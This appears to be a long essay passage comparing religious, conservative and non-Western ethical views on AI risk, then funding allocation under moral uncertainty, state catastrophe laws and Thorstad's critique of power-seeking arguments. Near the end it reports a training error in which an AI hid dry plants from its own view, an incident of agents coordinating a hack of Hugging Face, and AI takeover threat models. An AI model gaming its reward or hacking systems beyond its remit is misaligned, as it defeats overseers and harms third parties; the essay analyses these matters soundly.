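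The Commission's view also rules out letting a trillion happier AI systems gradually replace humanity, as in the earlier example. The Vatican's 2025 note calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" and warns that treating it as a being greater than ourselves is a form of idolatry, in which people worship their own work.

Both documents emphasise what people pass on in person to future generations. The Vatican accepts that AI can help pupils by giving quick feedback, but thinks it can't replace a teacher's physical presence and example. The Commission values knowledge passed from one generation to the next, and holds that individuals form their identity partly by belonging to a people with its own language and customs.

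It warns of two ways this can go wrong. A people may close itself to outsiders to defend its ethnicity, language or territory, or it may dissolve into an anonymous global culture that markets control. Someone who accepted both warnings could fund a minority-language school but would not let it teach contempt for its neighbours.

### Three American conservative positions

Conservatives in the United States share some of these concerns but disagree about what to do. *A Conservative Approach to AGI*, an essay in the Claremont Institute magazine The American Mind, calls the alignment problem "original sin in silicon", meaning that AI will inherit its makers' flawed intentions and pursue them with superhuman ability. America's founders limited government because they knew that people are not angels, and the essay argues that AI needs limits for the same reason.

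The essay offers three principles:

- Smaller bodies should do whatever they can do well, so states can experiment with AI policy, but existential risks need federal and international coordination.
- The United States should lead in AI and build liberty, dignity and the consent of the governed into it.
- Each generation has duties to the others in Burke's partnership, which may mean choosing not to build some capabilities, especially ones that could escape human control.

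The comparison with original sin explains only some of the danger. The model that learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin did so because its training didn't distinguish between the two goals, not because its designer was corrupt. Engineers of good character can make that mistake, so they also need good tests.

The second and third principles also conflict if staying ahead requires a capability that might escape control. The essay calls the race with China real but does not explain which principle should take priority. An international agreement could satisfy both, so the coordination in the first principle matters more than the essay's brief mention of it suggests.

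Geoffrey Miller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, goes much further. Miller, a psychology professor, told an audience of conservative politicians, officials and activists that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He puts the chance of extinction at well over 50%, but devotes most of the talk to what would happen if humanity survived:

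- AI companies would choose the values that tutoring systems teach children.
- Nobody would have a job, and families would live on welfare payments.
- People would prefer AI companions to human husbands and wives.
- Superintelligence would become a false god that offers no real love, mercy or salvation.

Miller puts the cost of supporting everyone at $20 trillion a year, almost two-thirds of American GDP, and asks how long AI companies would keep paying the taxes to fund it. His concern is close to the gradual disempowerment argument, but he adds that even reliable payments would take away the dignity of work and families' need for one another.

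He probably overstates how completely AI would replace people. Anyone who shares his view of religion and marriage will want a human priest and a human spouse, however capable the machines are. But that kind of demand might not support billions of jobs.

Miller sees little use in technical safety work, because these harms would follow even if superintelligence did what its makers intended. He wants a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence research, backed by strict treaties and a campaign to ostracise anyone who tries to build it. He does not object to narrow AI, and advises a company that uses it to match people who want to marry.

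### Whether a ban would enforce itself

Miller says the United States and China are racing off a cliff, so once both realise this, neither will be tempted to break a ban. That depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose a government gives a score of 10 to building it safely and gaining an advantage over its rivals, −100 to a catastrophe, and zero to keeping the ban. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of secretly breaking the ban is

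10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

Cheating has a positive value when the risk, p, is below about 9%. At a 50% risk, its value is −45, and Miller is right that nobody should be tempted. At 5%, its value is 4.5, so a treaty would need inspections and penalties to restrain governments that are less worried than Miller.

Miller could reply that success would also be a disaster, because it would destroy work, marriage and religion. The 10 would then become a negative number, and cheating would never be worthwhile. A government that cares mainly about power may disagree.

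In a comment on the talk, Kaj Sotala welcomed reaching out to conservatives but objected that Miller was attacking the AI safety community as well as AI companies. Sotala expected this to make sympathetic listeners discount the people who understand the problem best. Miller answered that stigma is his side's main source of social power, and that safety research often just makes companies look responsible. Stigma might discourage some researchers from joining AI companies, but a treaty would also need experts who can tell when someone is breaking it, and many of them work in the community Miller criticises.

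### A conservative case for ambitious technology

John Ehrett argues that conservatives have options besides surrendering to technology or retreating from it. His 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, *Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?*, draws on Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik's reading of the two creation stories in Genesis. In the first, Adam must master his surroundings, while in the second he is contemplative and enters a covenant with God. Soloveitchik thought people need both sides, so Ehrett concludes that wanting to transform the world is part of being human.

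Ehrett writes about large technology companies rather than AGI. He would make internet infrastructure a public utility, answerable to the communities it serves. A local government could then refuse to pay for server upgrades that support ever more immersive virtual worlds if it thought those worlds would harm children. He also wants storage that protects records from decay and later editing, and buildings that last for centuries.

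Local control lets a town decide what its library looks like, but refusing to upgrade the town's servers achieves little if residents can use servers elsewhere. The same problem would limit any town's attempt to keep out an AI companion or tutor.

Ehrett's most surprising source is Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian who thought God had given humanity the task of physically resurrecting everyone who has ever died. Fedorov regarded this as children's duty to their ancestors. Ehrett finds the plan ghoulish and fears it would produce unending life without glory, but he admires how Fedorov based a technological ambition on an old religious duty.

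Duties to the dead can lead to very different conclusions. Dees derived from them an obligation to treat traditions with respect, while Fedorov derived a programme that was more radical than most transhumanist programmes and that the International Theological Commission could hardly accept.

### Confucian ethics

Confucians hold that people become good through their relationships, such as those between parent and child or between friends. They learn to act well in these relationships through *li*, or ritual, which includes everyday courtesies as well as ceremonies. In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong uses this idea to explain how technology could weaken moral skills. If people deal with machines where they once dealt with one another, they get less of the practice that teaches them to be moral.

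Suppose a robot can bathe and feed an elderly man better than his daughter can. He is more comfortable and she has more free time, so the robot is an improvement if we count only welfare. On a Confucian view, she may also lose an important way of becoming a good daughter. This gives her a reason to keep doing some of the work, although it doesn't justify leaving her father in pain or making her give up a life of her own.

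In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, JeeLoo Liu focuses on making robots behave well by building them around Confucian virtues, including loyalty to an assigned role, consideration for others, and humaneness. This can conflict with preserving roles for people, because a robot that performs its role perfectly may take over one that a person needed to perform.

Loyalty could also be dangerous in an AI that serves a would-be dictator. Confucian writers address this danger with the duty of remonstrance, which requires a good minister to object when a ruler does wrong. An AI built on this model would challenge an unlawful order and might refuse to carry it out, behavior similar to the safeguards researchers recommend against coups.

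Harmony is just as contested. The *Analects* distinguish harmony from sameness, which suggests that a harmonious society needs different voices. That would be a reason to avoid having everyone write with the same few AI models. But governments can invoke harmony to justify censorship, so anyone making a Confucian case for regulating AI needs to make clear who may disagree with the regulator.

### Buddhist ethics

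Buddhist ethics begins with suffering, which it traces to craving and to the false belief in a permanent self. It extends compassion to every being that can suffer. Soraj Hongladarom, in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics: A Buddhist Viewpoint* (2020), therefore argues that an excellent AI system must both perform well technically and help to relieve suffering.

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor and colleagues connect intelligence with care, meaning concern about the difference between how things are and how they should be. They suggest that a commitment like the bodhisattva's vow to work for the liberation of all beings could guide the design of AI. But a system committed to ending suffering could still do terrible things if it misunderstood what suffering is, so alignment research would still be necessary.

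Peter Hershock's *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021) is more concerned with what AI does to its users. Systems that predict and satisfy people's wants can capture their attention and strengthen their cravings. A perfectly obedient assistant might make this worse by giving people whatever they asked for.

Buddhists have more reason than the Vatican to take digital minds seriously, since an AI that could suffer would deserve compassion whether or not it resembled a human. Buddhism gives less support than totalism to creating as many happy minds as possible. Very long lives would not solve the basic problem of death and rebirth, which in traditional Buddhist cosmology happen even to gods who live for immense ages.

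Traditional Buddhists can give two reasons against ending all life, which their emphasis on suffering might otherwise seem to favour. The first precept forbids killing, and they believe that those who died would be reborn and go on suffering. Secular Buddhists who reject rebirth can't use the second reason, so they must rely on the rule against killing or on the value of the good that people can still do.

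### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a family of southern African ideas often summed up by the saying that a person is a person through other people. Sabelo Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), objects to the assumption that rationality makes someone a person. If relationships matter most, AI does serious harm when its makers exclude marginalised communities, turn people's lives into data for sale, or concentrate wealth and power. These practices damage the relationships through which people flourish, even if average income rises.

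In *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021), Thaddeus Metz challenges totalism more directly. He argues that AI systems should not simply maximize total welfare, because doing so neglects human dignity, group rights and the special claims of family. For example, an AI system that distributed a school budget could respect group rights by keeping classes in a language with few speakers, even if closing them would slightly benefit more people.

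African philosophers disagree about how far a community may define a person. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that people acquire personhood by degrees as they take on duties in their community, and can fail to achieve it. Kwame Gyekye replied that individuals have a worth and rights that don't depend on their community's approval. A government that took Menkiti's view could try to justify using AI to score citizens on how well they fulfil their duties, and Gyekye's view gives those citizens a much firmer defence.

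Menkiti's view could also raise the question of whether an AI system that took on duties in a community might become a person. Someone who bases dignity on shared human nature would say no, but someone who emphasises participation would need another reason to exclude the system, such as its inability to share people's joys and losses.

### Where they part from longtermists

Most of these writers, like many longtermists, could support a treaty that slowed the race to superintelligence and kept humans in control. But the two groups would want the treaty to protect different things, and that would matter once researchers made the technology safer. A totalist who believes superintelligence could bring about a vast, happy future would then want to lift the restrictions, while Miller would want to keep them because he thinks even safe superintelligence would ruin what makes life worth living.

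They also disagree about what a good long-term future would contain:

| Issue | Why a totalist might favour it | A religious objection | A religious argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling space | It allows far more happy lives | Buddhists aim to relieve suffering, not to multiply lives | Ehrett wants to extend families and faiths to other worlds |
| Digital minds | Their welfare counts if they are conscious | The Vatican rejects any substitute for humanity | Buddhist compassion covers anything that can suffer |
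| Radical life extension | People can enjoy more good years | The Commission rejects the search for immortality on Earth | Fedorov saw defeating death as a duty to ancestors |

Not all conservatives want humanity to stay small. Ehrett, for example, supports settling space and hopes to see churches, synagogues and mosques on Mars. A totalist might prefer to fill Mars with digital minds if they would be happier or more numerous, but for Ehrett that would defeat the purpose of settling it.

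The disagreement over work and family is harder to settle by changing the design of a future society. A totalist cares about both because they usually make people happier. If medicine, entertainment and AI companions made people happier than marriage and paid work do, a totalist should accept losing both. Miller would call that society ruined. Metz's argument suggests a less extreme objection, that family members have claims on one another which other sources of happiness can't cancel.

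### What they would fund first

Someone who follows the Vatican's order of concern should put safeguards against misuse first, including limits on autonomous weapons. Preventing lock-in comes second, since concentrated power and constant surveillance threaten people's freedom. Cultural practices come third because the Vatican considers teaching, family and belonging to a people part of human development. Slowing AI comes fourth and alignment research fifth, because they mainly address dangers the Vatican considers less immediate. If AGI arrives sooner than the Commission expects, these last two should rank much higher.

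Miller would rank slowing AI development first by a wide margin, and he would make the halt permanent. Next he would put protecting education, work, marriage and religion, followed by preventing AI companies from locking in their own values. He would rank alignment research last, behind safeguards against misuse, because he thinks it helps companies keep developing AI.

The principles in the American Mind essay support a more conventional order of priorities: first alignment research, then refusing to build uncontrollable systems, preventing lock-in, guarding against misuse and protecting cultural practices. The essay's emphasis on American leadership makes a long pause less attractive unless other countries join.

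The scholars from other traditions give different reasons for ranking cultural practices and lock-in higher. Wong's argument supports protecting the everyday relationships in which people learn to be good, and Mhlambi's supports spreading control over AI more widely. Hongladarom and Doctor would give alignment research a high priority, provided it aims at compassion as well as obedience.

Few of these requests include a budget. Banning a weapon, limiting surveillance or refusing to build a system mostly requires laws and inspectors, and the main drawback is that people give up the technology's benefits. Protecting teachers, apprenticeships and care within families would need public money every year, and these thinkers ask for more of it than a totalist would usually spend.

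## Dividing money and writing rules when moral views conflict

A foundation's trustees may disagree about which of these moral views is right, and a single donor may be unsure. Both still have to decide how to divide the money. Legislators have a similar problem, because a law applies to people who disagree about what it should protect.

### Four ways to divide $100 million

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on AI. Its trustees think there is a 30% chance that totalism is right, a 40% chance that only people alive today count, and a 30% chance that a tradition-based view is right. The table shows how much good $1 million does on each view, scored from 0 to 10. The scores are invented but follow the rankings in earlier sections. No group can make good use of more than $40 million.

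| Group | Totalism | People alive today | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Preventing lock-in | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Slowing development | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Cultural practices | 0 | 1 | 9 |

One procedure is to maximise expected value across moral views. The trustees multiply an option's value on each view by the probability that the view is right, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord defend this in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) for cases where the views measure value on comparable scales.

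The trustees might compare the scales by counting lives saved. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted population estimate and minimum figures for risk imply that $1 million of AI safety work is worth a million lives to a totalist, but 80 to someone who counts only people alive today. A point is therefore worth 100,000 lives on the totalist scale and eight on the present-people scale. If a point on the tradition-based scale is also worth eight lives, the trustees should split the money as a totalist would, with $40 million for alignment research, $40 million for preventing lock-in and $20 million for slowing development. This holds even if they give totalism only a 0.1% chance of being right.

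Large enough stakes can outweigh any doubt about whether they are real, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Some accept it as an unwelcome consequence of expected-value reasoning. Converting other losses into lives is also doubtful, since someone who thinks a language is irreplaceable may have no idea how many lives it is worth.

The trustees could instead act on whichever view they think most likely. They would then fund alignment research and safeguards against misuse, spend the rest on slowing development, and ignore the other views, even though they think there is a 60% chance that one of them is right.

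With separate budgets, each view controls a share of the money equal to its probability, so totalism gets $30 million, people alive today $40 million and tradition $30 million. Alignment research is the first priority under all three. If each budget contributes to it in proportion to its size, $60 million is left, of which $18 million goes to preventing lock-in, $24 million to safeguards against misuse and $18 million to cultural practices. The size of the totalist's stakes doesn't affect this split. But the budget managers need to coordinate, or they might all spend everything on alignment research, or each might hold back and hope that the others will pay for it.

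A moral parliament lets the views trade. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat a person's decision as a bargain between parts of the self, each committed to a different theory. A standard solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, looks at how much each view gains compared with having no deal. If separate budgets are the alternative to a deal, the parliament should choose the allocation that maximises

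(T − 586)^0.3 × (L − 712)^0.4 × (C − 658)^0.3

T, L and C are an allocation's total scores for totalism, people alive today and tradition. The subtracted numbers are the scores under separate budgets, and the exponents are the probabilities of the three views. The last column of the table shows the best deal, rounded to the nearest million.

| | Expected value | Separate budgets | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
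| Alignment research | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Safeguards against misuse | 0 | $24 million | $4 million |
| Preventing lock-in | $40 million | $18 million | 0 |
| Slowing development | $20 million | 0 | $40 million |
| Cultural practices | 0 | $18 million | $16 million |
| Total score for totalism | 920 | 586 | 724 |
| Total score for people alive today | 660 | 712 | 736 |
| Total score for tradition | 620 | 658 | 668 |

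All three views do better in the parliament than with separate budgets. Totalism loses its work on lock-in, and the view that counts people alive today loses most of its work on misuse, because slowing development scores nearly as high on each view as the work lost. Totalism does not dominate, since multiplying all its scores by a million would multiply the formula's result by the same factor for every allocation, leaving the best allocation unchanged.

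The deal depends on the list of projects and on what happens if talks fail. If slowing development were not an option, there would be much less to trade. Supporters of a view could also try to improve their position by arguing for a different starting point.

### How large funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains why this large grantmaker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides its money among four worldviews. One favours measurable gains in health and wellbeing, one favours preventing global catastrophes, one favours scientific and technological progress, and one gives weight to animals.

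Coefficient Giving's main argument against concentrating its giving is that worldviews may have no common scale, so nobody can say on neutral grounds which has the most at stake. It adds that returns fall as a cause receives more money, and that working in several areas makes it easier to change course. It still takes the case for concentration seriously. An investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one, and a philanthropist has even less reason to hedge because there is no charitable equivalent of bankruptcy.

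Falling returns alone would not protect the smaller views in the $100 million example, because the totalist's favourite project would have to become thousands of times less effective before another view's favourite looked better. The argument therefore rests mostly on the claim that the views share no common scale, which Coefficient Giving admits is controversial. Its example of a view that is hard to compare with others is one that "prizes present-day reciprocity and shared social bonds", but none of its four worldviews is like that, so someone who cares about cultural continuity would get no budget.

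*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) gives rough 2025 figures for more than 70 organisations that try to direct donations to where they do the most good.

| Source of money in 2025 | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (about $1 billion) | 35% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone, including Coefficient Giving (about $2 billion) | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
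| Everyone except Coefficient Giving | 70% | 10% | 5% | 15% |

One organisation therefore largely determines how much money goes to catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller, and its grants are more concentrated. In 2025 it gave 86% of its $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025).

The balance of Coefficient Giving's grants is shifting quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One $160 million grant, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, exceeds the $157 million that the funder's technical AI safety team gave in all of 2025. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in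 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

Global health funding is growing too. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for projects GiveWell recommends and expected this to be a little over 10% of its giving for the year. If that forecast holds, AI will receive well over half of the year's total.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving spent more than five times as much on AI as on biosecurity, whereas Shulman and Thornley's package for governments allotted about 30 times as much to biological defences as to AI. The difference is partly because governments buy expensive equipment and run monitoring systems, while philanthropists mostly pay for people and research. But someone who counts only people alive today, and so ranks misuse alongside alignment, should still ask whether the next dollar would do more good in biosecurity.

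### What Rethink Priorities' tools recommend

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a moral parliament that anyone can use. The user chooses how many delegates represent each worldview and how the delegates reach a decision.

The method used to decide between conflicting moral views can greatly change how money is divided. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025), who runs Rethink Priorities, kept the moral views and the facts fixed and changed only the method. Depending on the method, at least 75% of the money could go to global health, to animal welfare or to catastrophic risks. Adding a tenth project to the original nine also changed the results substantially under the Borda method, a form of voting that awards points for each place in a ranking.

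Davis concludes that nobody should be confident that one cause is best. He thinks the philosophical arguments for any one method are weaker evidence than a single randomised trial, which effective altruists already treat with suspicion. This is a good reason to distrust a procedure that puts everything into one cause. It is also a reason to treat the output of any parliament, including the one in the $100 million example, as a rough guide at most.

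A small aversion to risk shifts Davis's results towards global health and animals, as one would expect, since bednets are much more likely to save someone.

Rethink Priorities has since built a more detailed model to guide its Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them to other funds. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model allocates a notional $200 million in $2 million steps, and each fund becomes less attractive as it receives more. The model averages the results of six methods for combining worldviews. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund distributed just over $700,000 in its first round.

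Two of the model's settings let users apply views that reject totalism. The model counts the years lived by people born later separately from the years saved for people who already exist, so a user with a person-affecting view can give the later people no weight. This greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction but leaves the value of bednets almost unchanged. Users can also set a separate weight for effects in each of six periods. A pure time preference of 1% a year would give effects 10 to 19 years away a weight of about 86%, those 20 to 99 years away a little over half, and those in the following four centuries 9%. Some of Rethink Priorities' own worldviews ignore everything after about 100 years.

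With either setting, how well AI safety does depends mainly on the estimated risk and how much a grant reduces it. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among AI, biological and nuclear risks than in its other recommendations, because its estimates of those risks are very uncertain.

The model is of little use to someone with a tradition-based view. It includes no fund for cultural practices, and Rethink Priorities says its versions of non-consequentialist theories are only proxies, because the model has to reduce every option to a single score.

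### What state laws count as a catastrophe

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to prepare for catastrophes. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
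- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight
- an AI evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

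These definitions fit a government that protects people alive today. They count deaths, injuries and damage but do not mention the loss of future generations. New York's original figures of $1 billion and 100 people imply $10 million per person, which matches the value of a statistical life. California's figures imply $20 million, although legislators may not have intended either pair as an exchange rate.

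A totalist can still support the laws, because anything that could kill everyone could also kill 50 people. But the laws put a disaster with 51 victims in the same category as extinction. A totalist would want stricter duties for larger possible disasters, perhaps including a ban on deploying a system until outside experts agree that it is safe.

Permanent dictatorship is a larger gap in California's definition of catastrophe. If a head of state used obedient AI systems to cancel elections and take over the courts without killing anyone, this would not count, because the systems would not have evaded control or acted without human oversight. People with a wide person-affecting view should put preventing lock-in first, so they would add a duty to test models for hidden loyalties and to report any attempt to create them.

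The threshold is objectionable on complaint-based views. The 1,000 patients whom faulty hospital software turned away in the earlier example might never fall under the definition of catastrophe, because each incident could have fewer than 50 victims. Other laws on medical safety or discrimination may cover such cases, so the best remedy might be to enforce those laws rather than change the definition.

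| View | What it would add | What it might remove or relax |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Stricter duties for larger disasters, and rules against lock-in | Duties aimed only at smaller disasters |
| People alive today | A comparison of the lives saved with the cures delayed | Rules that cost more than they save |
| Complaint-based views | Protection for individuals harmed in separate incidents | The minimum number of victims |
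| Discounting at 3% | Faster reporting and earlier audits | Rules against harms that are many decades away |
| Tradition-based ethics | Public review of effects on teaching, work and minority languages | Little, though Miller would replace the whole approach with a ban |

The tradition-based additions would be the hardest to write into this kind of law. A language disappears over decades, so its loss does not fit a requirement that developers report incidents within 72 hours. Education and labour law would suit such protections better.

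### Whether ethics or evidence explains the disagreement

People who argue about AI risk seem to disagree mostly about how the world works. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several AI models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, and to identify the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagreed.

| Source of disagreement about existential risk | Share |
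|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% |
| Forecasts | 26% |
| Present facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |

Values accounted for even less of the disagreement about jobs, at 7%, but for a third of the disagreement about AI companions. One guest's evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness could not settle whether a chatbot's company is as good as a person's. This dispute resembles the one between totalists and people who defend traditional family life.

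The study is useful for understanding why guests on one podcast disagree about whether AI is dangerous, but less useful for understanding why people disagree about spending. Two of the guests, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they did not have to say in their debate how many malaria deaths they would accept to make extinction less likely. Moral differences matter most when people have to make that kind of choice.

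Coefficient Giving's recent growth shows how much spending can change when beliefs about the facts change but the moral outlook stays broadly the same. The organisation says its AI work is urgent mainly because there are signs that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive admits that people who expected rapid progress had made much better predictions than he had. He warned in the letter, published in March, that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but within months the organisation was on course to almost triple it.

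Evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* criticizes a leading argument for expecting an AI takeover. The argument is that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it and may permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Proponents of the argument therefore have to show that AI systems will care so little about anything else that they would accept a catastrophe to gain power.

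One way to support that claim is to point to training errors, such as when an AI rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts they will lead to AI that is willing to disempower humanity, because language models understand instructions far better than simple game-playing systems do. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research.

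The other support is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the best one requires staying on three times out of four.

Thorstad answers with an imaginary "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can never leave. If Dreamland offers enough options, the same theorem implies that most AI systems would go there and stay, and so would be easy to contain. If a sensible AI would see that all these states are much alike, we can learn little about what it will do by counting its options. Designers also don't choose goals at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the street, even though there are many more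 ways to harm her than to help her.

The objection to the theorem is strong, because the theorem does not describe how training produces goals and so can't show by itself that a takeover is likely. The evidence from GPT-4o is much weaker, because a model can give the right answer in a chat and still behave badly when it acts on its own. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. The incident shows that polite refusals are a poor test of what agents will do, though it does not show that AI systems want to rule the world. Someone who funds AI safety because of a 1% risk doesn't need to believe that a takeover is likely.

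Suppose Thorstad persuades a donor to lower their estimate of AI risk from 1% to 0.1%. If spending $1 billion on AI safety removes a hundredth of the risk in either case, every moral view should then value that spending a tenth as much as before.

| View | Lives saved per $100 at a 1% risk | At a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism, restricted population estimate | 1,000 | 100 |
| Only people alive today | 0.08 | 0.008 |
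| Everyone, with a 3% discount rate and danger in ten years | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Bednets, for comparison | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For the two views in the middle, this change reverses the choice between AI safety and bednets. The totalist still prefers AI safety by a factor of 4,000. So most non-totalists' choice of donation can depend on their beliefs about the facts, whereas a totalist who accepts these population figures would switch to bednets only if the estimated risk were thousands of times lower. Choosing between totalism and counting only people alive today changes the stakes by a factor of 12,500, far more than the tenfold range in experts' estimates of the risk.

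Thorstad's criticism would also change what people with each view fund within AI. It concerns systems that seek power for themselves, so it doesn't lower the danger from human dictators and criminals. A totalist would move money from alignment research to preventing human-led lock-in, someone who counts only people alive today would move it to safeguards against misuse, and someone with a tradition-based view would move it to cultural practices. SB 53's provisions on AI that escapes control would matter less, but those on weapons would matter as much as before.

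Doubts about AI takeover would therefore make moral disagreement more important in practice. In the $100 million example, only alignment research ranked first under all three views. If their supporters lost confidence in it, they would have to argue about the other $40 million as well.
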